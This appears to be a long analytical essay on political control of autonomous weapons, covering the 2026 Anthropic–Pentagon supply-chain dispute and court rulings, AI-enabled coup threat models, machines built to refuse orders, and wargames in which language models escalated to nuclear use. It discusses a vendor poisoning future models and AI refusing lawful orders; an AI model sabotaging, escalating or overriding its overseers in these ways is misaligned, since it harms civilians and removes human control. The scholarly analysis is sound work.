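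American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work permitted many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. In January 2026 a memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the "any lawful use" demand to every contract for AI services.

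Anthropic gave different reasons for its two exceptions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be very grave. On surveillance, the company argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address.

The dispute came to a head in about a week:

- On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.
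- On 26 February Amodei publicly refused.
- On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally made the designation, and Anthropic received notice the next day.

The threats were hard to reconcile, because invoking the Defense Production Act would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, while the designation implied that it was a danger. On 2 March Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote a memorandum calling the company an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

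### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts on 9 March. One was section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, the part that covers the armed forces. The other was section 4713 of Title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. News reports often described the rulings as contradictory, but they concerned different laws:

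| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest conduct covered | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Bad motive required | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because of a contract dispute |
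| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's main technical argument had failed. Michael had warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the company had no access to models running on the Pentagon's systems, so the government argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining claim was that it could not trust the company, which it based largely on Anthropic's statements to the press. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a hearing.

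Lin also ruled against Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, which she found the law had never authorised. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), she made her March injunction permanent. The Pentagon remains free to choose a supplier other than Anthropic.

The appeals court in Washington ruled two to one. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as "manipulating" it, whatever the trainer's intentions, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He and Judge Neomi Rao had "no quarrel" with Lin's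 conclusions about the other law.

The majority disagreed with Lin about motive, partly over the same evidence. The Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after Amodei publicly criticised its position. The majority took such continued dealings as a sign that the Pentagon was not punishing the company for its opinions. Lin thought they showed that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its product. She also pointed out that the two restrictions had been in place for about two years, during which the government praised Claude and gave the company a high security clearance.

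*National Law Review* suggests that the majority's broad reading of "manipulate" could apply to any developer who can push updates to an application. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress meant deceptive or subversive conduct. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor will have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

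The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but it does not bar the rest of the government from using it. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every contractor, according to the Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, with no decision announced, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major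 cases since 2018.

The judges in both courts decided how leaders may treat a company that objects, not whether the United States may use autonomous weapons. That is still a useful check, because officials who punish critics will hear less criticism. But judges are reluctant to supervise the military directly. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed a financial risk to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*).

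### Who decides what counts as acceptable use?

The government argues that the state decides which lawful uses of a weapon are acceptable. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and said these decisions did not belong to "unelected tech executives". Many people who dislike Hegseth could agree with that. Nobody elected Amodei, and voters who think he has made a bad decision cannot remove him. If companies could decide according to their own values, one could forbid autonomous weapons and another could insist on them.

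Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objects to the uncertainty when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the appeals majority feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

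Anthropic replied that it restricted categories of use and left operations to the military. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. This is a good distinction, because an open restriction in a contract leaves the Pentagon free to buy elsewhere, while an executive who can approve or forbid individual strikes is part of the chain of command.

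Two episodes complicate this defence. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told those present that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the restrictions. If he is right, the offer was probably meant to be helpful, but it would have made the company a judge of particular operations, which interferes with command more than a restriction with no exceptions does.

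Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Records from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California contain no sign that the company tried to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to it. The appeals majority nevertheless cited a dispute about the operation as a reason to doubt that Claude would work when the military needed it.

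Training also affects whether the restrictions in a contract are open. Lin accepted that Anthropic could not technically enforce its usage policy for defence work or see how the Pentagon used its models. The appeals majority noted the company's admission that it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. Both can be true, because a company can change its next model even if it cannot change one already running. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should catch refusals of whole categories of work but might miss rare ones. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling Claude "a fundamental black box". Such opacity is a reason for caution about every supplier of these models, including those that accept the Pentagon's terms.

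Another view is that Congress should make these rules, rather than the Pentagon or Anthropic. The phrase "any lawful use" makes this view more attractive, because it commits the military only to limits set by law. No American statute generally bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09, which is only a policy. The Pentagon's promise therefore leaves much of the decision to the Pentagon itself for now. If Congress required a person to approve certain kinds of attack, the same clause would oblige the Pentagon to obey. Anthropic would then have less reason to seek its own exception, and Hegseth could not call a rule made by Congress a veto by unelected executives.

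This seems the best answer in principle, but after Libya, expecting Congress to act quickly would be optimistic. Until it does, a supplier's refusal does some good by making the question public, but it does little to prevent the use the supplier objects to. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

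Suppliers are more useful as a source of information, because their engineers may be the only people who can tell a minister a weapon's error rate. Thirty-eight employees of AI companies warned the district court that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about what these systems can safely do. If leaders punish a company for saying its product is not ready, the next company may not tell the minister about its product's error rate.

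### Soldiers who refuse

Political leaders also need soldiers to carry out their orders, and soldiers have sometimes refused, with very different results. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and his troops entered the city under other officers. In August 1991 members of the Soviet KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup they were supposed to be helping collapsed.

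The law supports some refusals. Following a plainly unlawful order generally does not excuse a soldier who commits a war crime, and German law forbids soldiers to obey an order that would make them commit a crime. Freedom of conscience can also protect a refusal in Germany. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff stopped working on a military software project because he feared that it would support the invasion of Iraq. A military court demoted him, but the Federal Administrative Court cleared him on grounds of conscience in 2005.

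Even reminding troops that they can refuse illegal orders can bring an accusation of sedition. In November 2025, during the campaign against drug boats, six Democratic members of Congress did so in a video to American troops, and President Trump called it "seditious behavior".

A machine that does whatever its commander wants would remove this check. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Law-Following AI* about "AI henchmen", systems that would break the law whenever doing so served the people they work for. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, and that AI could replace those people.

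Suppose an illegal order needs 500 soldiers, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. If machines reduce the number of people to 20, that chance rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. Real soldiers influence one another, so they are more likely to refuse together or obey together than this assumes, but a plot still becomes easier when fewer people have to join it.

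Soldiers' consciences are an imperfect safeguard. At My Lai in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between villagers and the soldiers who were about to kill them, but the soldiers' company had already murdered hundreds of people. Soldiers can also refuse lawful orders, as when an army refuses an elected government's order to leave the presidential palace.

### Machines that refuse

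O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to obey a core set of laws even when the people they work for tell them not to. Davidson and colleagues recommend something similar for military AI. A drone built this way might refuse to fire on its own country's parliament, whoever gave the order. Davidson and colleagues also want governments to divide control of military AI so that no small group can command enough force to take over.

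The obvious objection is that a machine that refuses orders has itself escaped political control. The appeals court's majority worried that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage". A minister whose drones refuse to carry out a lawful attack she has ordered is in much the same position as one whose generals refuse. But she cannot argue with the drones, and they will all refuse together if they run the same software.

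False refusals would also be common if machines made broad legal judgements. Suppose a force receives 10,000 orders, of which ten are unlawful, and its software refuses nine of the unlawful orders and 1 per cent of the lawful ones. Only nine of its roughly 109 refusals would be right. Commanders would soon want an override, and if any commander could use it, the software would not stop an unlawful order from political leaders.

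It is harder to decide whose view of the law the software should follow. The administration said the boat strikes were lawful, but many lawyers said they were not. Drones that followed the Justice Department's opinion would have fired, but if they had followed their maker's opinion instead, a company would have overruled the president, this time without a contract that anyone could read. Courts could settle some of these disputes, but usually long after the attack.

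These difficulties count against having a drone judge the legality of orders in general, but much less against building in narrow rules that a legislature has written. Suppose a parliament passes a law that bans armed drones from attacking anything inside the country and requires engineers to build that limit into every drone. If the limit then blocks an attack the president has ordered, the drone is outside his control but still under parliament's, so he cannot fairly complain that it has escaped political control. Parliament can debate and repeal the rule, and voters can find out who supported it.

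Somebody also has to protect the rule from the people it restrains. If the defence ministry can remove it with a software update, it will last only as long as the ministry wants it to. Parliament could require two digital keys for any change, one held by the ministry and the other by a parliamentary committee, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to arm them. The drawback is that the drones would be useless if gunmen attacked the parliament building while the committee was trapped inside. The government would have to send soldiers, who could see the people they were being told to shoot.

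## Strategic restraint and its link to legitimacy

A country with a watchful parliament, honest suppliers and soldiers who refuse illegal orders could still fight more wars after buying autonomous weapons than before, because parliament might vote for every war. Many supporters of political control, however, think it makes states use less force, and that this restraint makes the remaining force more legitimate. These two claims need separate evidence.

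A state may show strategic restraint about widening a war but not about prolonging it. The United States never sent an army into North Vietnam, partly because it feared bringing in China, but it kept fighting in the South for years. In 1991 the American-led coalition attacked Iraq's forces on an enormous scale, then stopped after about 100 hours of ground fighting, once it had driven them out of Kuwait. Strategic restraint also differs from care on the battlefield, since a government can use accurate weapons and obey every rule that protects civilians and still start wars it could have avoided.

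### Why politics might slow a war down

A general's job is to win the war, but a political leader must also consider what else the war might damage. In Korea, General MacArthur wanted to attack bases in China, which might have helped his troops. President Truman refused because he was also responsible for the defence of Europe and did not want a much larger war. Truman dismissed MacArthur over the dispute.

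Immanuel Kant gave a different reason in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that if a government needs its citizens' consent to go to war, they will hesitate, because they would have to do the fighting, pay for it and repair the damage. A monarch who treats the state as his property gives up none of his banquets or hunting parties, so he can go to war for trivial reasons.

Decisions also take time, and in a crisis a delay can prevent a war. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. President Kennedy and his advisers had agreed a few days earlier to respond to such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible, but Kennedy decided to wait. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that he would withdraw the nuclear missiles.

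All of this can also work against restraint. A leader who fears losing office may prolong a hopeless war because ending it would mean admitting failure. Citizens may want revenge more than they fear war. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, only one member of the US Congress voted against authorising force. A government can also use a pause in fighting to prepare a bigger attack.

### Cheaper force

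Kant's argument depends on citizens bearing the burdens of war. The philosopher Peter Asaro worries that robot soldiers will make it easier for leaders to take an unwilling nation to war, since a government that can promise few casualties has less to explain. *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2015) calls the public's reluctance to lose its own soldiers a powerful constraint on democracies. Other governments may face some of the same pressure. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* mentions reports that Russia also tried to keep its soldiers out of danger during its air campaign in Syria.

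Remote control already keeps pilots out of danger, an effect that is easily blamed on autonomy. As Walsh and Schulzke point out, replacing a drone pilot in Nevada with software cannot make her any safer. One side can also avoid casualties without drones, as NATO did in 1999 when it bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days and lost nobody in combat.

But autonomy can make force easier to use in other ways. An autonomous drone can attack where jamming would stop a piloted one, and a crew that used to fly one aircraft can launch 50. A government could therefore widen a war without training more pilots. It could also avoid calling up reservists, a measure that makes citizens ask what a war is for.

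Autonomy may also remove the pauses in which leaders can choose restraint. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a fear of "flash wars", in which autonomous weapons act so fast that a conflict escalates before anyone intends it to. If, in 1962, a drone with standing permission to destroy any battery that fired had been over Cuba, Kennedy would have had no opportunity to wait.

A war that does one side little harm may also last longer, because that side's citizens have less reason to demand an end to it. An enemy who cannot reach that side's soldiers may attack civilians instead. According to E-International Relations, some scholars argue that the great technical advantage of Western forces encourages terrorism and so prolongs conflicts.

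Still, a constraint on going to war prevents good interventions as well as bad ones. In October 1993, 18 American soldiers died in and after a battle in Mogadishu. Six months later, partly because of that experience, the US government did not intervene in Rwanda while soldiers and militias murdered at least half a million people in about 100 days. If autonomous weapons had made a rescue less dangerous for American soldiers, that would have been a point in their favour. Walsh and Schulzke also raise this possibility.

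### Can a defensive war be disproportionate because of its weapons?

Most people think a country may defend itself against an invasion. Roff, in *Lethal autonomous weapons and jus ad bellum proportionality*, argues that even this would be wrong if the country planned to fight only with autonomous weapons. Her argument concerns the requirement that a war not cause harm out of proportion to its aims. In outline:

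1. To judge whether a war is proportionate, one has to compare the world with the war to the world without it.
2. Only benefits connected to the just cause count, such as keeping one's territory, but every foreseeable harm counts.
3. Fighting with autonomous weapons would make a peace settlement harder to reach, start an arms race and spread the weapons to other states.
4. With these harms included, the war is disproportionate even in the clearest case of self-defence.

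The second step, which Roff takes from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, seems reasonable. Creating jobs in arms factories doesn't make a war of defence any better. The third step is a prediction, and whether it supports the conclusion depends on how large the harms are. Dozens of militaries already have autonomous weapons, so another country using a familiar kind may add very little to the arms race, but the first country to release thousands of drones that hunt people might add a great deal.

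Roff's comparison also has to include what happens if the country does not fight. Its people would live under occupation, and other aggressors might conclude that invasion is worthwhile. If the country could defend itself with soldiers instead of autonomous weapons, the harms she describes might be a good reason to do so. Otherwise, those harms would have to be worse than losing the country. They could be, but showing this would take much more evidence than a general expectation of an arms race.

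A broader version of the objection is that autonomous weapons will make wars more frequent, and so do more harm than good overall. Nobody knows how to calculate this, because it would require estimating how each war affects the length and severity of the next. The nineteenth-century Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke's claim that the kindest way to fight was to finish quickly raises a similar problem. The philosopher Michael Walzer replied that this might fail over a series of wars, since the other side can drop its restraint too. There is no general rule about whether the wars then become shorter or longer.

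Proportionality depends on how the harm done by force compares with the value of its aim. People who defend autonomous weapons as "more proportionate" mistakenly treat it as a property of the weapon, like accuracy. A missile that always lands within a metre of its target can still be part of a war that kills 10,000 people over a worthless island.

It is also unclear what should count as a war. If two countries' drone boats sink one another for a week and nobody dies, counting this as one war, like the Falklands War, would show that war had become more common, but not that anything had become worse. The fear of more frequent war may still be reasonable, but a simple count of wars cannot show whether it is.

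A related objection is that cheap weapons could tempt a president to attack when he could have negotiated, which would break the rule that war must be a last resort. The usual answer is that the president is then at fault, not the weapon, because he had the same duty to try reasonable alternatives whatever weapons he had. That is correct about his duty, but people who design institutions also have to plan for leaders who neglect their duties.

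### What states owe their soldiers

The philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that commanders carrying out a worthwhile mission should not expose anyone to a deadly risk that does not help it succeed. On this view, a commander who sends a pilot over an air-defence battery when a drone would do the job equally well has wronged the pilot. *Philosophy, drone strikes, and conditional arguments* (Bertram, 2012) discusses the controversy over Strawser's claim that drone warfare might be permissible, or even obligatory. Strawser was writing about remotely piloted aircraft, but his point about needless risk applies to any machine that replaces a person.

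If governments need to be made to hesitate before going to war, it is better to require a vote, or a public account of the people the war is likely to kill, than to keep soldiers in danger for that purpose. It would be hard to tell a dead soldier's parents that their daughter had to be in the tank to make parliament think more carefully.

Strawser's argument, though, applies only if the mission is justified and the drone does the job as well as the pilot would, which includes sparing civilians. It does not help a government that should not be fighting at all. *The Drone Wars and Just War*, an article from the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America, cites Walzer's view that the risk soldiers accept to protect civilians shows how seriously their people take just war. If a soldier at a checkpoint can walk up to a car and see children in it, while a drone would fire from a distance, the soldier's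 safety does not by itself justify using the drone.

Some critics, including the legal scholar Paul Kahn, object to riskless war itself. Kahn argues that soldiers may kill each other only because each side puts the other at risk, so a side that faces no danger may not kill. Applied strictly, this principle would also forbid using long-range artillery against an army that has none, and few people believe that gunners must expose themselves to enemy fire. Kahn's argument is more persuasive as a warning that one-sided killing starts to resemble punishment, which normally requires some proof of guilt.

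### Does the public want more war when the weapons are safe?

Walsh and Schulzke tested how much public support for war increases when weapons are safer. In early 2015 they recruited more than 3,000 Americans through an online labour market and gave each a made-up news story about a planned attack in Yemen. The attack used drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops, and had one of four goals: fighting terrorists, punishing a state that threatened oil shipments, stopping mass killing, or protecting a foreign government from its internal enemies. Each of the 12 versions had roughly 300 readers.

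Readers supported drone strikes more than ground troops for all four goals. They also preferred drones to piloted aircraft, except when the goal was to stop mass killing. But the differences were small. On a four-point scale, changing the weapon moved average support from just below "somewhat approve" towards "somewhat disapprove". The gap in support between drones and ground troops was about as large as the gap between men and women. Support also varied with the goal of the attack and was highest for fighting terrorists.

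A small effect can still decide a close vote. Suppose sending drones instead of troops adds five percentage points to support for a war. If 48 per cent of voters would support sending troops, 53 per cent would support sending drones, which is a majority. If only 30 per cent would support sending troops, drones would raise support to just 35 per cent.

Because the experiment assigned stories at random, it is good evidence that the stories caused the differences, but it is weaker evidence about real wars. Each participant read one short article and answered at once, without hearing opposition politicians or seeing funerals on television. The drone stories also said that no American would be at risk, which governments cannot always guarantee once the enemy retaliates. And a president may start a war even if most voters oppose it or few of them hear about it.

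### Losing a drone

The public's first reaction concerns starting a war, but whether a war widens depends more on how each side responds to its losses. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. The next month Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The presence of a crew may explain the different responses, but the two incidents could have differed in many other ways.

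Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave them 30 minutes to plan a response to the loss of an American reconnaissance aircraft near a disputed border. In four games the aircraft was a Predator drone, and in the other three it carried a crew of four, who all died. He tried to hold everything else constant.

None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes. They preferred protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force. One player joked about sending the enemy a bill, and another said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes. "The gloves are off," said an army colonel on one of them. Two of the three would also have sent forces across the border to bring back the bodies.

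Seven games is a small number, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If three of the seven teams were going to choose strikes whatever they had lost, chance would put exactly those three in the crewed games only one time in 35, or about 3 per cent. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who favoured a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

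The wargames show how officers might reason, which a survey cannot. But they had no opposing team, so they did not test whether the enemy would have retaliated. The players were officers and other military staff, and ministers might worry more about voters. In June 2019, though, a president reacted much as the drone teams did. After Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million, Donald Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board. The United States responded with a cyberattack.

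Uncrewed weapons may make states more willing to start a confrontation and less willing to escalate it. Lin-Greenberg (2025) concludes in *The Remote Revolution* that drones do both. In a Boston University talk described in Pardee School's *The Remote Revolution*, he called the first effect a moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when they bear less of the loss. One of his wargames suggests that a rival may also be more willing to shoot at a drone, because it expects little retaliation.

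Drones increase the total number of wars only if the extra confrontations they cause outweigh the lower chance that each one escalates. Suppose that with crewed aircraft a region has 10 confrontations in a decade and each has a 20 per cent chance of becoming a war, for an average of two wars. If drones cut that chance to 5 per cent, the average would rise only if the region had more than 40 confrontations. None of these experiments shows how many more confrontations drones cause, so they cannot settle whether drones make war more common.

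Lin-Greenberg's finding is about how teams respond to losing a machine, and it is weak evidence of how a government would respond when a machine kills its soldiers. The border drone that shot five soldiers was still flying afterwards, but the neighbouring government had lost five people, which puts it in the position of the teams that lost a crew.

### Machines that act before their owners

In a 2020 wargame by the American research organisation RAND, both sides had AI and autonomous forces, and the speed of these systems led to unintended escalation. The players also changed their systems' levels of autonomy to show how determined they were. This second result poses a problem for the principle of political control, because the people in charge chose to loosen human control as a threat, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel.

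The researchers also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. If a ship turns away slowly to show that it is leaving, a person may recognize a concession while the software registers only a change in the target's heading.

RAND presented this work as exploratory. A wargame like this can reveal a failure that planners had not considered, but it cannot show how often that failure would happen. The finding can still be a reason for precautions. According to Breaking Defense, expert players in a game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed aircraft and vessels even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated. A rule that keeps an American drone from swerving at a Chinese one reduces the risk of an accident even if no one else follows it.

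### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Software may also affect restraint by advising leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announced intention. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

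The models used nuclear weapons often:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Went as far as threatening strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars in the last column happened because the simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen slightly less extreme actions. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so once.

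In more than 300 turns, no model chose any of the eight concessions available, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. The mildest action the models took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 per cent of their choices.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. It also went from losing every open-ended game to winning six of the eight with a deadline, perhaps partly because its opponents had learned to expect restraint. But only particular scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

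*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a different result. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had AI players act out a border crisis between nuclear powers. The players could write any move they liked, and at first they had no assigned goal. They found ways out of the crisis, and did so again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

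This could mean that the structure of a game causes much of the escalation, and that the models are less warlike than they look. But League and Dawson had only a few runs of each version and say they cannot tell whether the goal or the free choice of moves made the difference. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model, changing one of these two factors at a time.

Neither experiment shows what a government would do. Payne's models had no voters, no allies and no families in the target area. His 21 games had no human players for comparison, but he cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Newer models may also behave differently.

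If League and Dawson's explanation is right, it matters for political control because leaders set the goals. A minister who asks a model how to end a border dispute might get a list of compromises, while one who asks how to win it might get a plan for a nuclear strike. In both cases the model would have done what was asked, and the restraint, or the lack of it, would have come from the minister.

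### Are politicians more restrained than officers?

Feaver and the political scientist Christopher Gelpi studied the disputes in which the United States threatened or used force between 1816 and 1992. They found that when veterans made up a larger share of the country's political leadership, the United States was less likely to start a dispute but used more force once it was in one. This history does not fit well with the picture of cautious politicians and aggressive generals that the case for civilian control often relies on.

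Feaver and Gelpi also found that veterans' opinions about using force were closer to those of serving officers than to those of other civilians. This suggests that people with a military outlook are more restrained about starting wars but less restrained about how hard to fight them. MacArthur showed this lack of restraint in fighting, as did the wargame teams that lost a crew, although those teams faced a crisis only because someone had sent the aircraft.

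This evidence is limited because veterans in Congress are politicians who have to win elections, so they may behave differently from generals in power. Jessica Weeks found that dictatorships run by military men started more conflicts than those run by civilian parties. An officer's caution may therefore depend partly on having to persuade someone else. In a democracy, a general who thinks a war is foolish can say so, and a politician has to overrule him to start it.

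A recent American example shows civilian control working against restraint. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth favours "maximum lethality" and has complained about "stupid rules of engagement", according to *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, an article on the progressive American news site Common Dreams. It reports that he has overseen the dismantling of efforts to reduce harm to civilians. He also announced a new command for autonomous warfare at a congressional hearing in 2026. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the site that focusing solely on lethality was incompatible with protecting civilians.

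Supporters of looser rules argue that tight ones endanger soldiers and let an enemy fight longer. That may be true in some wars, but the argument has the same weakness as Moltke's claim, because the other side can also fight harder in response. A government that loosens the rules for how its forces fight does not necessarily want more wars, although the rule for a border drone could start one.

Political control passes on the restraint that leaders already have but does not create it. If an elected government loosens the rules and officers obey, political control has worked as intended. In Feaver's account, civilians have the right to be wrong, which includes the right to be less restrained than their generals. Autonomous weapons could strengthen the effect of looser rules, because software will not quietly interpret an aggressive order cautiously, as a reluctant colonel might.

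### Restraint and justification

Even when political control produces restraint, the remaining force is not automatically justified. If a country seizes one village from its neighbour, kills three people and stops, it has used much less force than it could have, but it still had no right to the village. Hardly anyone now defends the world's inaction during the Rwandan genocide, although it was highly restrained.

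Restraint matters to normative legitimacy because of the duties of last resort and proportionality. A state breaks the first duty if it attacks before trying to negotiate, and the second if it goes on bombing after it has achieved its purpose. Holding back in those situations meets a condition of justified force, but a state that holds back while an ally suffers a massacre it could easily stop may be doing something wrong. Restraint also cannot replace legitimate authority, since a colonel has no right to start even a very small war on his own.

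### Restraint and acceptance

Restraint may do more for perceived legitimacy, at least when people notice it. In a 2016 survey experiment by Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace, Americans supported drone strikes less after reading criticism that the strikes violated international law. Paul Lushenko, an American army officer and political scientist, has studied perceptions of legitimacy more directly, by varying what a strike is for and who constrains it. This is better than asking only about approval, because a person may approve of a strike because it killed a terrorist and still doubt that the government had any right to carry it out.

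But people can also accept autonomous weapons because they improve safety, even without any restraint in their use. In another 2016 study, Horowitz found that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when doing so would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them when they feared that other countries or armed groups were doing so. Neither change required a smaller war or fewer deaths on the other side. The later survey research on accidents and targeting risks suggests that people care about errors too, so a government could win support by making its drones more accurate and then use them twice as often.

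The need for acceptance can restrain leaders as well. In August 2013 the British government wanted to join American strikes on Syria after a chemical attack near Damascus. The House of Commons voted against it by 285 to 272. President Obama then decided to ask Congress for approval, which he looked unlikely to get. In September Russia and the United States agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons, and the strikes did not take place. The agreement gave Obama another reason to hold back, but if he had not felt he needed support, he might have attacked before anyone proposed it. The coalition that stopped in Kuwait in 1991 had a similar reason for caution, because several of its Arab members had joined to free Kuwait, not to conquer Iraq.

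Public pressure on a government depends on people knowing what it is doing. Lin-Greenberg notes that a government can hide the loss of a drone more easily than the loss of a pilot, since there is no prisoner or funeral. That secrecy can help end a crisis and makes a war less likely to widen, because neither side has to respond in public. It also makes a war easier to prolong, because a government can run a long campaign without asking whether citizens accept it.

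It also matters whose acceptance leaders need, because a leader who needs the approval only of voters at home has little reason to take the deaths of people abroad into account. Walsh and Schulzke surveyed Americans about hypothetical attacks in Yemen because they wanted to know what limits an American president. A survey of Yemenis might have produced very different answers. E-International Relations describes a deep sense of injustice and helplessness among people who live under drones, and reports that most of the states in favour of banning autonomous weapons are developing countries, many of which have been invaded by richer ones.

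Suppose that after the border drone kills five soldiers, 70 per cent of citizens on the drone's side approve of the shooting, mainly because none of their own guards died. Ministers may read this as permission to put armed drones along the whole border. On the other side, 95 per cent call the shooting murder. The killings were wrong because the patrol was not attacking anyone, and they would have been just as wrong if both poll results had been reversed.
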